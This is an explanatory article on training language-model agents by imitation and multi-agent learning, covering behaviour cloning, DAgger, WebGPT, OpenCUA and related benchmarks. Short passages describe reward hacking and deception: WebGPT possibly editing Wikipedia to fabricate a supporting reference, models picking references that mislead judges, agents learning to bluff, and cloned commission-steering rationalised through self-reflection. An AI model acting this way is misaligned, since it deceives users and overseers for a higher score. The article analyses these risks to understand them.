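# Imitation learning and multi-agent learning as ways to train language-model agents to act as people want

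## What imitation learning and multi-agent learning are

Imitation learning and multi-agent learning are two ways to train a machine to choose actions. In imitation learning, a learner trains on records of someone else doing a task until it acts in much the same way. In multi-agent learning, several agents act in one environment, each has to deal with what the others do, and at least one learns from the results. Researchers worked on both with robots, cars and games before turning to language-model agents, which are language models that act over many turns by calling tools or sending messages and reading the results.

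The goal here is human-aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that the people concerned would endorse. An agent can score highly on a task without behaving this way. Suppose a user asks a travel assistant for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 May for under €200. The assistant finds one for €180 and pays with the saved card. The booking would get full marks on a test of route, date and price, but the user is less satisfied because the flight has an eleven-hour stopover that they would have liked to hear about first.

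### Copying an expert

At each turn the assistant receives an observation (a message, a page of search results, an error) and takes an action in response. Its policy, here the language model itself, is the rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The horizon is the number of steps in the task. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its observations, reasoning and actions in order.

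Suppose an experienced travel agent makes the booking while software records every screen and click. Her trajectory is a demonstration, she is the expert, and the model that copies her is the learner. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) also counts scripted controllers and already trained policies as experts, so anyone making a claim about "expert" data needs to specify the kind of expert.

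The plainest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which is supervised training that makes the expert's recorded actions more probable. If the demonstrations contain $N$ pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, training looks for the parameters that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

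where $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the learner gives to what the expert did. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, use this objective for language-model agents and point out that supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories is behaviour cloning under another name. A three-step demonstration shows the arithmetic, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

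| Step | What the travel agent did | Learner's probability for that action | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for flights on 12 May | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Picked the direct flight at €195 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Showed the user the price and asked before paying | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss is 2.30, which is minus the natural logarithm of 0.10. The 0.10 is the product of the three probabilities, and it is the learner's chance of matching the expert at all three steps if it meets the same situations. Raising the third probability from 0.25 to 0.50 would lower the loss to 1.61, and so would raising the first from 0.40 to 0.80 instead. The loss depends only on the probabilities the learner gave the expert's choices, so a step where a mistake costs the user €195 gets no more weight than one where a mistake wastes a second of searching.

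The formula contains no reward, which is much of its appeal. However, the learner sees only what the expert did, not what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, says that imitation can teach any behavior people can demonstrate, but not behavior they can only judge, and that the learner can at best become as good as its demonstrator. The second claim is a fair rule of thumb with one expert, but it is probably too strict when many people supply the demonstrations, since a learner may average out their individual mistakes.

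Language models already do something very similar in pretraining, when they read a great deal of human text and learn to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). An appendix to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) describes the correspondence, in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. The objective is then the same sum of negative log-probabilities, which *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) divides by the length of the text. When the action is a tool call, which is a string of tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

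The data differ, though. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) observes that text from the internet may contain a mathematical problem and its answer but omit the steps between them. Similarly, a travel blog may describe its author's trip to Oslo but omit the clicks it took to book the flight, which a demonstration would include.

### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts and the environment gives it a number called the reward. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, which is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. For the travel assistant, the reward could be 1 when the finished booking matches the route, date and budget, and 0 otherwise. A common method for language models is to run the same task several times and compare the attempts. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large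 Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) scores each attempt by its return minus the average return of the others. If one booking out of four succeeds, it gets +1 and each failure gets −1/3, so training makes the actions in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable. This method requires a reward that someone can compute, but Zhang and colleagues note that a website may accept a form without showing whether each field was right.

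Reinforcement learning usually uses on-policy data, which come from situations the learner itself reached. Demonstrations are off-policy data, because someone else reached the situations in them. The travel agent never mistyped the date, so her records do not include the page that appears after a mistyped date, and a learner that makes this mistake has no example to follow. The difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use is called distribution shift (many papers call this form of it covariate shift). One mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation, where further mistakes are more likely, and those lead to situations even less like those in training. This process is called compounding error. Santana lists several causes of the first mistake, including a network too small to reproduce the expert, too few demonstrations, and an environment that responds differently to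 the same action. How fast the errors grow with the horizon depends on assumptions that theorists have had to revise.

Some imitation methods use on-policy data, which the learner generates itself. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores each token of the learner's output. Rejection sampling fine-tuning uses a test instead of a teacher. The learner generates many attempts, then trains to imitate the ones that pass.

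Developers also combine the two approaches in sequence. They first train a model by imitation, then use it as the starting point, or base policy, for reinforcement learning. They often subtract a penalty from the reward when the new policy departs from the base policy, and they usually measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they divide each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base policy, take the logarithm, and average the result over the actions the new policy chooses.

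Suppose the base policy asks before paying 90% of the time and pays straight away 10% of the time, and reinforcement learning moves this to 50% each. The divergence of the new policy from the base is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.37, so the direction has to be stated. The penalty uses the first direction, which makes it large when the new policy often takes actions that were rare under the base policy. The divergence would be 0.11 for a policy that always asks and 2.30 for one that never does. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty as a way to stabilise learning and to limit drift from the instruction-following behaviour that supervised training produced, though a small divergence does not guarantee good conduct.

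### Learning among other agents

So far the travel assistant has been the only agent. When it talks to a hotel's booking agent, the standard way to describe the situation is as a Markov game. A Markov game consists of a set of agents, a set of states, the actions open to each agent in each state, a rule giving the probability of each possible next state once all the agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. The next state and each agent's reward depend on what all the agents do. If there is only one agent, the game reduces to the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning.

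*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts these games by their rewards. In a cooperative setting, the agents share one reward, as when a flight-booking agent and a hotel-booking agent work on the same traveller's trip. In a competitive setting, the rewards sum to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Two assistants bidding for the last seat on a plane are in a nearly zero-sum setting. All other settings are mixed-motive, as when a traveller's assistant and a hotel's agent both benefit from a booking but have opposing interests on price.

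Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is reinforcement learning in which several agents act in one environment and at least one of them learns. Unlike in single-agent training, an agent's environment changes when another agent learns. When the hotel's agent improves, a tactic that worked for the assistant last week may stop working. In naive MARL, each agent maximises its own reward and ignores that the others are learning too. Self-play trains a model against current or earlier copies of itself, which is convenient because the opponents improve as the learner does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes language models that practise reasoning this way in games such as poker. Piche and colleagues warn that an agent trained only against its latest self can end up beating recent versions but losing to old ones, which is the reason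 for using earlier copies too.

The standard small example of a mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two travel assistants book seats on the same flight for clients who are still making up their minds. Each can hold only the seats it needs (cooperate) or hold many and cancel most of them later (defect). With commonly used illustrative payoffs, A's listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
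|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two assistants that reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does.

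If the two assistants meet on every flight, each can respond to the other's hoarding by hoarding the next time, so cooperating may bring each a higher payoff over time. Changing the rewards can also make cooperation the better choice. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models mixed motives as a weighted mix of an agent's private payoff and a shared one. If all the weight is on the shared payoff, and that payoff is the sum of the two numbers in each cell, the cells become 6, 5, 5 and 2. Cooperating is then better whatever the other assistant does, so there is no dilemma. The dilemma returns when one of the two meets an assistant that somebody else trained on its private payoff.

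### Why either route might produce aligned behaviour

One argument for training on demonstrations is that good rewards are hard to write. For example, an assistant that checks with its user before every purchase is a nuisance, but one that never checks may buy something the user doesn't want. The right balance depends on the sum, the person and whether the ticket is refundable. A good travel agent can judge when to ask without being able to state the rule, and her records contain examples of that judgment. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) argued that outside very simple domains it is already difficult to define rewards that induce a particular behaviour. He also argued that imitation was far more widespread than it looked, since translation systems copy translators and image classifiers copy the people who label images. He expected the trouble with scaling up such techniques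 to be undramatic, in that they may stop working and developers will then replace or augment them. If he is right, it matters a lot what developers add to imitation and whether the copied good behaviour survives the addition.

Demonstrations also include the expert's faults. If a travel agent on commission steers customers towards more expensive hotels, behaviour cloning cannot distinguish that habit from her useful skills, so it trains the model to copy both.

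The argument for training an assistant among other agents is that some consequences of its actions depend on how people and other machines react. Training that assumes everyone else's behavior is fixed leaves these consequences out. Piche and colleagues mention a real case in which many language-model crawlers, competing to download training data, sent so much traffic to small code-hosting sites that some of them went down, though no crawler had to intend this. When others can react during training, a hotel can become less willing to deal with an assistant that broke a promise to it, so training can discourage broken promises without anyone writing a rule about them.

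In multi-agent training, an assistant learns whatever conduct the other agents reward, which is a weakness of the method. If the hotel's agent gives way to a bluff, reward-driven training makes the assistant more likely to bluff. Whether the training moves the assistant towards conduct that people would endorse therefore depends on who the other agents are and what their goals are.

### People, stronger models and simulated people

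Both methods need behaviour to learn from, which can come from people, a stronger model or simulated people. These sources are easy to confuse because all of them can produce an assistant that sounds like a competent person.

When an agent learns by copying people, its training data are recordings of human actions. The data are direct evidence of what those people did, including their mistakes, but good recordings are expensive.

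Copying a stronger model is cheaper than collecting demonstrations from people. Zhang and colleagues note that the trajectories used to train language-model agents may come from human annotators or from stronger language models that follow workflows people designed. They judge that the synthetic trajectories widen coverage but bring only incremental gains, because the recorded supervision is still static. The stronger model learned from human text, so an agent that copies it picks up some human conduct indirectly, along with the effects of the model's later training. This creates a further difficulty for alignment, because even if the agent copies the model perfectly, someone still has to check whether people would endorse the resulting behaviour.

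In learning among simulated people, language models play the customers, hotel clerks or audience, and their responses to the learner's actions shape its training. Unlike in imitation learning, the learner need not copy anyone. It adapts to one model's portrayal of how people respond, so if the simulated travellers never object to an eleven-hour stopover, a travel assistant will learn that nobody minds one.

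## Web and computer agents trained on human demonstrations

Real projects collect demonstrations much like the travel agent's log of screens and clicks. Developers pay people to do tasks on a computer and record what they do. Behaviour cloning on these recordings has rarely been enough by itself, and developers have added a good deal to it.

### WebGPT and its text browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used human demonstrations to teach GPT-3, the company's language model at the time, to look things up on the web. They took most of their questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-3 could already read a page and write an answer, but it had not been trained to use the commands of the researchers' text-only browser, so it needed examples of people using them.

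At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, part of the current page and a list of its past actions. It replied with one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling, quoting a passage to save it as a reference, or stopping. When the browsing ended, the model answered the question using the saved references.

The demonstrators used a graphical version of the same browser, with almost the same information and commands. Each step gave one training pair, consisting of the text summary and the command the demonstrator chose. The team collected 6,209 demonstrations at about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours of work. The demonstrators were 56 contractors, usually with an undergraduate degree or higher. Five of them provided about half of the data, so the learner was copying the habits of a small group.

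Nakano and colleagues then collected 21,548 comparisons, in which a contractor read two model-written answers to a question and said which was better. They used most of these to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The scores are scaled so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The cloned model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the researchers kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This takes more computation per question but no further training. People preferred the selected answers to the cloned model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. When the cloned model was instead trained further by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, people preferred its new answers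 58% of the time.

Collecting more demonstrations would have been a slow way to get the same improvement. Doubling their number raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13 points, which corresponds to being preferred 53% of the time. Being preferred 68% of the time corresponds to a gain of 0.75 points, or nearly six doublings. If the trend held that far, which nobody tested, the demonstrations would have taken more than 80,000 hours, whereas the comparisons took about 3,600.

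The selected answers also beat the demonstrators' own answers, 56% to 44%. Nakano and colleagues would not have expected imitation alone to pass 50%, though they say it might if the model made fewer random mistakes than the people it copied.

### Turning a recorded session into training pairs

WebGPT could read and quote but not fill in a form. A computer-use agent sees a screenshot and can click or type anywhere on the screen, which makes it more useful but harder to train. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released a set of such agents in *OpenCUA*, along with AgentNet, the 22,625 human-recorded tasks used to train them. The tasks cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites and average 18.6 steps.

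The annotators installed a recorder on their own computers. It ran in the background and saved video of the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the text structure of each window. One task can produce thousands of signals, so software reduces them to a few meaningful actions. Suppose an annotator moves the mouse to a date box, clicks, types "12 May" and presses Enter. The software discards the path of the mouse, joins the key presses into one string, and keeps three actions: a click at certain coordinates, the typed text "12 May", and a press of Enter.

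Each action also needs a screenshot of the situation in which the annotator chose it. To get this, the software goes back to before the pointer started moving and takes the last frame that looked different. A frame from the moment of the click would reveal where to click, because the pointer is already on the button.

The 634 annotators included 173 students, 294 people from the crowd-work site Prolific, and 167 employees of four annotation companies. They chose their own tasks using a list of about 200 applications and websites, or made some up after watching tutorials. They each completed about ten tasks an hour, and the work cost about $20,000 in all, or less than a dollar a task. The cost was low partly because of who they were, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may not know the most effective way to do a task, such as using a keyboard shortcut or writing a short script.

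A model trained directly on these pairs completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks in which a script checks the outcome. The team's main remedy was to have a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, add written reasoning to the human actions in AgentNet. One copy of Claude compared the screenshots before and after each action and judged whether the action was correct and necessary. If it was, another copy wrote reasoning that could have led to it, using a screenshot with the click marked in red. If it wasn't, the team excluded the action from training but kept it in the history so that the reasoning written for the next step could identify and correct the mistake.

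In a test on one 7-billion-parameter model, the new reasoning raised the OSWorld success rate to 15.3%, from 11.5% with a shorter style of reasoning. Training on 10,000 Ubuntu recordings and 17,000 from Windows and macOS, instead of 7,000 Ubuntu recordings alone, raised the success rate from 9.8% to 18.5%, even though OSWorld runs on Ubuntu.

The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, scored 45.0% on a corrected version of OSWorld, compared with 5.0% for the model it started from. Besides human demonstrations, it was trained on 8,000 trajectories produced by an agent built on OpenAI's o3 and on a large amount of general text and image data, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the demonstrations alone.

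The agents were also fragile. Wang and colleagues ran one of the smaller models 16 times with its random choices switched off and only trivial differences in the starting state, such as the system date. It solved 20.1% of tasks in a single run, but 38.6% at least once in the 16 runs. Those differences were enough to change whether it solved some tasks, as one would expect if errors compound.

### Human recordings and generated ones

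By 2026, it was no longer clear that people were the best source of demonstrations. In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) started with UI-TARS 7B, a computer-use model that already solved 26.3% of OSWorld. One pass of training on AgentNet's human demonstrations cut this to 8–10%. Training instead on 93,000 trajectories from a stronger model, Kimi-K2.5, raised it to 45.0%. OpenCUA-72B, which has about ten times as many parameters, had the same score, though the two teams may not have used the same version of the test.

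Jung and colleagues blame the human data for the drop, saying that most recorded tasks stay within one application, few require complex reasoning across applications, and crowd workers make mistakes. But other factors confound their comparison. Some of Kimi's trajectories began from OSWorld's own example desktops, so they probably resembled the test more than recordings from annotators' own computers did. The model trained on Kimi's data also scored only 11.7% early on before recovering, so part of the drop may come from retraining a finished model on a new format. Training time does not explain the whole gap. After about as many steps as the AgentNet run, models trained on Kimi's data scored 27.3% with no special data selection and 30.9% when the team balanced the data across combinations of applications, though two other selection methods led to scores below 27.3%.

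The two teams' results are compatible if AgentNet helps a general model that is still learning to use a computer but harms one that has already learned. When Jung and colleagues had Kimi generate tasks, they also gave it instructions from AgentNet as examples of style, so human work still shaped the generated data.

Other developers have moved in the same direction. *Fara-1.5* (2026) generates demonstrations because human ones are slow and expensive to collect. Models attempt tasks, and verifiers judge whether they succeeded. The largest resulting agent completes 72.3% of Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of browser tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) relies on tasks whose outcomes software can check, and adds demonstrations of behaviour that a model would struggle to discover on its own. Human recordings may still have a role in specialised work. *CUA-Suite* (2026) reports a shortage of good recordings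 of such work and provides continuous video of experts using professional desktop software.

Agents trained mainly on openly released human recordings have not been the strongest for some time. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 already outscored OpenCUA-72B, 61.4% to 45.0%. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What a recording leaves out

A recording of the travel agent shows that she clicked on the €195 direct flight, but not whether she chose it for the price or to spare the customer a stopover. A model trained on the recording needs that reason to choose correctly when the next customer's direct flight costs €400. In AgentNet, Claude wrote the missing reasons after seeing the clicks, so even a plausible explanation may not be the annotator's actual reason.

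The demonstration also omits the flights she rejected, what would have happened if she had chosen them, and some of what she knew. For example, WebGPT's demonstrators could remember every page they had read, but the model had only a summary of the current state.

Other gaps come from how developers collect the data. AgentNet's consent form forbade recording private or sensitive information, and reviewers rejected tasks that contained any. This was the right way to treat the annotators, but it left the dataset with few examples of how a careful person handles a password or a bank card, where mistakes can do the most harm. Claude also rewrote the annotators' vague goals more precisely, so the dataset has fewer of the vague requests that real users make.

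### Trying the actions that the expert did not take

One remedy for situations missing from the demonstrations is to have an expert step in when the learner goes wrong, but this takes more of the expert's time. Zhang and colleagues get some of the missing information without further work from the expert. At each situation $s_i$ in the demonstrations, the learner proposes several actions $a_i^j$ that differ from the expert's. Software carries out each action and records the resulting situation $s_i^j$. When booking a flight, this could be the error message after an invalid date. They call this data, which includes no rewards, "early experience" and test two ways of using it.

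The first is implicit world modelling, in which the learner trains to predict what each action leads to:

$$L_{\text{IWM}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j).$$

This loss has the same form as the behaviour cloning loss, but the learner predicts the next situation instead of the expert's action. The learner then does ordinary behaviour cloning on the demonstrations. The total number of training updates is the same as for plain imitation, so longer training does not explain the gains.

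The second is self-reflection. The learner sees the expert's action and its result next to the alternatives and their results, and writes an explanation $c_i^j$ of why the expert's action was better. It then trains to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action $a_i$, given only the situation:

$$L_{\text{SR}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i).$$

In one example, the user wants a shirt for under $20, the expert clicks on a blue one at $15, and the learner proposes a red one at $30. The explanation is that the red shirt is over budget, a lesson that also applies to other purchases.

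Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with plain imitation in eight environments. The figures below are for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They show the percentage of tasks completed, except for SearchQA, where they measure overlap with the correct answer.

| Environment | Source of the demonstrations | Plain imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | Supplied with the benchmark | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
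| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks in text) | Supplied with the benchmark | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (multi-day itineraries) | Generated with a language model's help | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (calling software tools) | Generated with a language model's help | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | A language model's successful attempts | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (multi-step questions) | A language model's successful attempts | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
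| WebShop (online shopping) | People | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (website tasks) | People or models | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods beat plain imitation in every test, including those with the two other models. But success rates on WebArena-Lite stayed under 10%, and only WebShop clearly tests how well agents copy people. On WebShop, early experience using an eighth of the 1,571 human shopping sessions beat plain imitation using all of them.

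The explanations helped only when the learner had seen what the alternatives led to. In another test, the learner wrote reasons for the expert's actions without that information, and training on them cut WebShop success from 47.3% to 25.0%. This is some reason to be cautious about adding reasoning to recordings afterwards, as the OpenCUA team did, although Claude at least saw the screens before and after the annotator's action.

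Demonstrations also remained useful once a reward was available. On WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.8% after reinforcement learning without demonstrations, compared with 80.5% when reinforcement learning started from plain imitation and 91.4% when it started from world modelling.

Trying out other actions is safe in a simulated shop. One of the alternatives in the training data is pressing "Buy Now", which on a real site would spend someone's money. Zhang and colleagues note that most real settings lack a reliable simulator or a standard way to reset after a mistake.

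The self-reflection prompt instructs the learner to justify whatever the expert did. If the expert was steering customers to earn a commission, the learner would write arguments for doing so and then train on them.

### Completing the task and doing what the user wants

Most of these evaluations measure only whether the agent finished the task. OSWorld's scripts check the outcome, and Zhang and colleagues use each benchmark's official score. Wang and colleagues also built an offline test that compares each of the agent's steps with a list of actions that annotators considered acceptable. This comes closer to measuring whether the agent acts as a person would, but it still counts only steps towards the stated goal. Wang and colleagues mention Computer Agent Arena, where people judge which agent they prefer on open-ended tasks, but did not use it to evaluate their own models.

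A task score can miss requirements that the user didn't state, as in one training example from WebShop. The request is for blue wireless headphones under $130. The human demonstrator opens a page for children's headphones at $24.99 and selects blue, and the learner's reflection gives the matching colour as the reason for the choice. The request doesn't mention a child, and an adult would probably return these headphones even though they meet every stated condition.

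WebGPT's evaluation comes closer to measuring what people want, since people judged its answers. But the judges were contractors following detailed instructions, not the people who had asked the questions, and two contractors agreed only 73% of the time. The contractors compared answers and references, not the browsing that produced them. Nakano and colleagues warn that judging answers this way rewards a model for picking references that will convince the judges, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

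The WebGPT paper also notes that if the browser had allowed the model to fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. According to the paper, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behaviour if the model ever happened to try it. Behaviour cloning would not, since no demonstration contains it.

Users would want an agent to notice when it cannot go ahead yet, and two parts of BFCLv3 test this. In one part, the request lacks a necessary detail and the agent should ask for it. In the other, the agent lacks a tool it needs and should recognise this before the tool arrives in a later turn. Zhang and colleagues trained only on tasks where nothing was missing. Plain imitation raised Llama-3.1-8B's success on tasks of this kind from 6.7% to 16.0%. Success also rose on tasks with a missing detail, from 4.0% to 10.7%, but fell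 on tasks with a missing tool, from 8.0% to 1.3%. Self-reflection reduced success on the missing-tool tasks to zero.

This evidence is weak. The scores mostly differ by multiples of about 1.3 points, which suggests around 75 tasks in each part, so the fall may be from six successes to one. Another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, improved slightly on missing tools after imitation but got worse on missing details. Still, one might expect this kind of loss from demonstrations in which the expert never had a reason to stop.

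## Why small copying errors can grow with the length of a task

The human recordings in AgentNet average 18.6 steps, but an agent that handles an afternoon of office work might need hundreds. Even a very good copy of an expert makes the occasional mistake, and a longer task gives it more chances to make one. If every mistake did the same amount of harm, a task ten times as long would have ten times the total harm. Behaviour cloning can do far worse because of compounding error.

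### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose each step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's error rate, meaning the average probability that it picks a different action from the expert in the situations the expert reaches. With $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy, the bound is

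$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The argument is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that Ross and Bagnell analysed this case.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in situations that the expert would have reached too. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $i$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_i$, its error rate at that step of the expert's trajectories. These rates average $\varepsilon$, so they add up to $T\varepsilon$.
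2. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$, which is no more than $T\varepsilon$.
3. Training gives no information about what the learner does after a mistake, so the bound assumes the worst, a full extra unit of cost at every step. Each of the $T$ steps then adds at most $T\varepsilon$ to the expected cost, which makes $T^2\varepsilon$ in all.

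For a worked example, suppose the error rate is the same at every step and the learner can never undo a mistake. A travel assistant might buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, so that the hotel, the seat and the airport transfer it books afterwards are all useless. Step $t$ is lost if the assistant has made a mistake at or before it, which has probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. The expected number of lost steps is

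$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] = T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With one mistake per thousand steps, or $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this gives:

| Horizon | Chance of no mistake | Steps lost if mistakes are permanent | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 1.25 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
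| 500 | 61% | 107 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 4,008 | 5 | 25,000 |

Going from 50 steps to 500 multiplies the permanent losses by about 85. For short tasks, these losses are roughly half of the bound. They reach the full bound only if all the mistakes fall on the first step. A learner that errs 5% of the time at the first of 50 steps and never again has the same average error rate, and loses 2.5 steps on average. The quadratic growth must eventually stop because the learner cannot lose more steps than the task has. At 5,000 steps, the bound is five times the length of the task, so it no longer limits the loss.

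A model that writes one item after another can have the same problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item. At test time, it has only its own previous output to predict from. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula for this example gives 1.2 expected mistakes in 50 steps and 92 in 500.

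The fourth column of the table, which is as important as the third, shows the loss if the learner gets back on course one step after each mistake. That loss is just $\varepsilon T$, or half a step in 500. The quadratic bound in the third column is the worst case, and a real task may fall anywhere between the two. Researchers have since measured this kind of drift in software agents.

### DAgger and recoverability

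The obvious remedy is to find out what the expert would do in the situations that the learner gets itself into. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed training a separate policy for each step, in order, on the situations that the earlier policies lead to. This gives a better guarantee but means training 500 policies one after another for a 500-step task. Ross and colleagues replaced it with DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which trains one policy for all steps:

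1. The expert does the task several times. Software records each situation with the expert's action, and the developers train a first policy on these pairs by behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy attempts the task, and software records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert goes through these situations and gives the action they would have taken in each.
4. The developers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones.
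5. They train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 5 for a chosen number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the travel assistant mistypes a date in step 2, the travel agent shows in step 3 how to correct it. In an optional version, the expert takes some of the actions during step 2, and their share shrinks from round to round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with situations that later ones will never meet, but Ross and colleagues found that the version without it often works best. They report that DAgger beat earlier methods on two video games. The expert was a human player in a racing game and a near-optimal planning program in *Super Mario Bros.*

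DAgger's guarantee rests on a different bound. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon'.$$

To see why, suppose the expert does the whole task, then the learner does the first step and the expert the rest, then the learner does the first two steps, and so on until the learner does everything. Each change adds at most $u$ times the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at the new step. Adding up the $T$ changes gives a total of at most $uT\varepsilon'$.

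$u$ measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. If the expert can always correct a mistake by losing three steps, $u$ is 3, and a learner with an error rate of 0.001 loses at most 1.5 steps in 500. If a mistake is permanent, as with the non-refundable ticket, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger teaches the learner to recover as the expert would, so it doesn't help with mistakes the expert couldn't recover from.

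The exception is when the cost function counts only disagreements with the expert. In that case $u$ is never more than 1, even in environments where mistakes can't be undone. A learner that buys the wrong ticket can therefore still do what a good travel agent would do next, such as admitting the mistake at once, even though the trip is ruined. That has some value for human-aligned behaviour, but a task score would not measure it.

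DAgger also has drawbacks that the short formula doesn't show. In its guarantee, $\varepsilon'$ is the lowest error rate that any single available policy could achieve over all the collected situations. If the model is too weak to imitate the expert in all of them, $\varepsilon'$ may be well above the error rate on the original demonstrations. The number of rounds in the guarantee also grows roughly with $uT$, and in each round the expert has to judge every step of the learner's attempts. This is expensive when the expert is a person, but a teacher model can do it cheaply, as in on-policy distillation, which is closely related to DAgger.

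### Behaviour cloning with enough data

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, so it doesn't show how low that rate gets with a certain number of demonstrations, or whether the rate changes as tasks get longer. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra studied both questions for the log loss, the usual loss for behaviour cloning.

They measured how far the learner's trajectories depart from the expert's as whole sequences. If $P(\tau)$ and $Q(\tau)$ are the probabilities that the expert and the learner produce trajectory $\tau$, the squared Hellinger distance between them is

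$$D = 1 - \sum_\tau \sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)}.$$

$D$ is 0 if the expert and the learner behave identically and 1 if they never produce the same trajectory. If the expert always produces the same trajectory, $D$ is 1 minus the square root of the learner's chance of reproducing it. In the table above, the learner had a 61% chance of getting through 500 steps without a mistake, so $D$ would be about 0.22.

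Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the expert's, and minimises the log loss on $n$ demonstrations. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and ignoring constant factors,

$$D \lesssim \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}, \qquad J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi) \lesssim R\,D,$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set, $J_r$ is expected total reward and $R$ is the most that the total reward can vary. The second inequality is for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. The horizon appears in neither formula.

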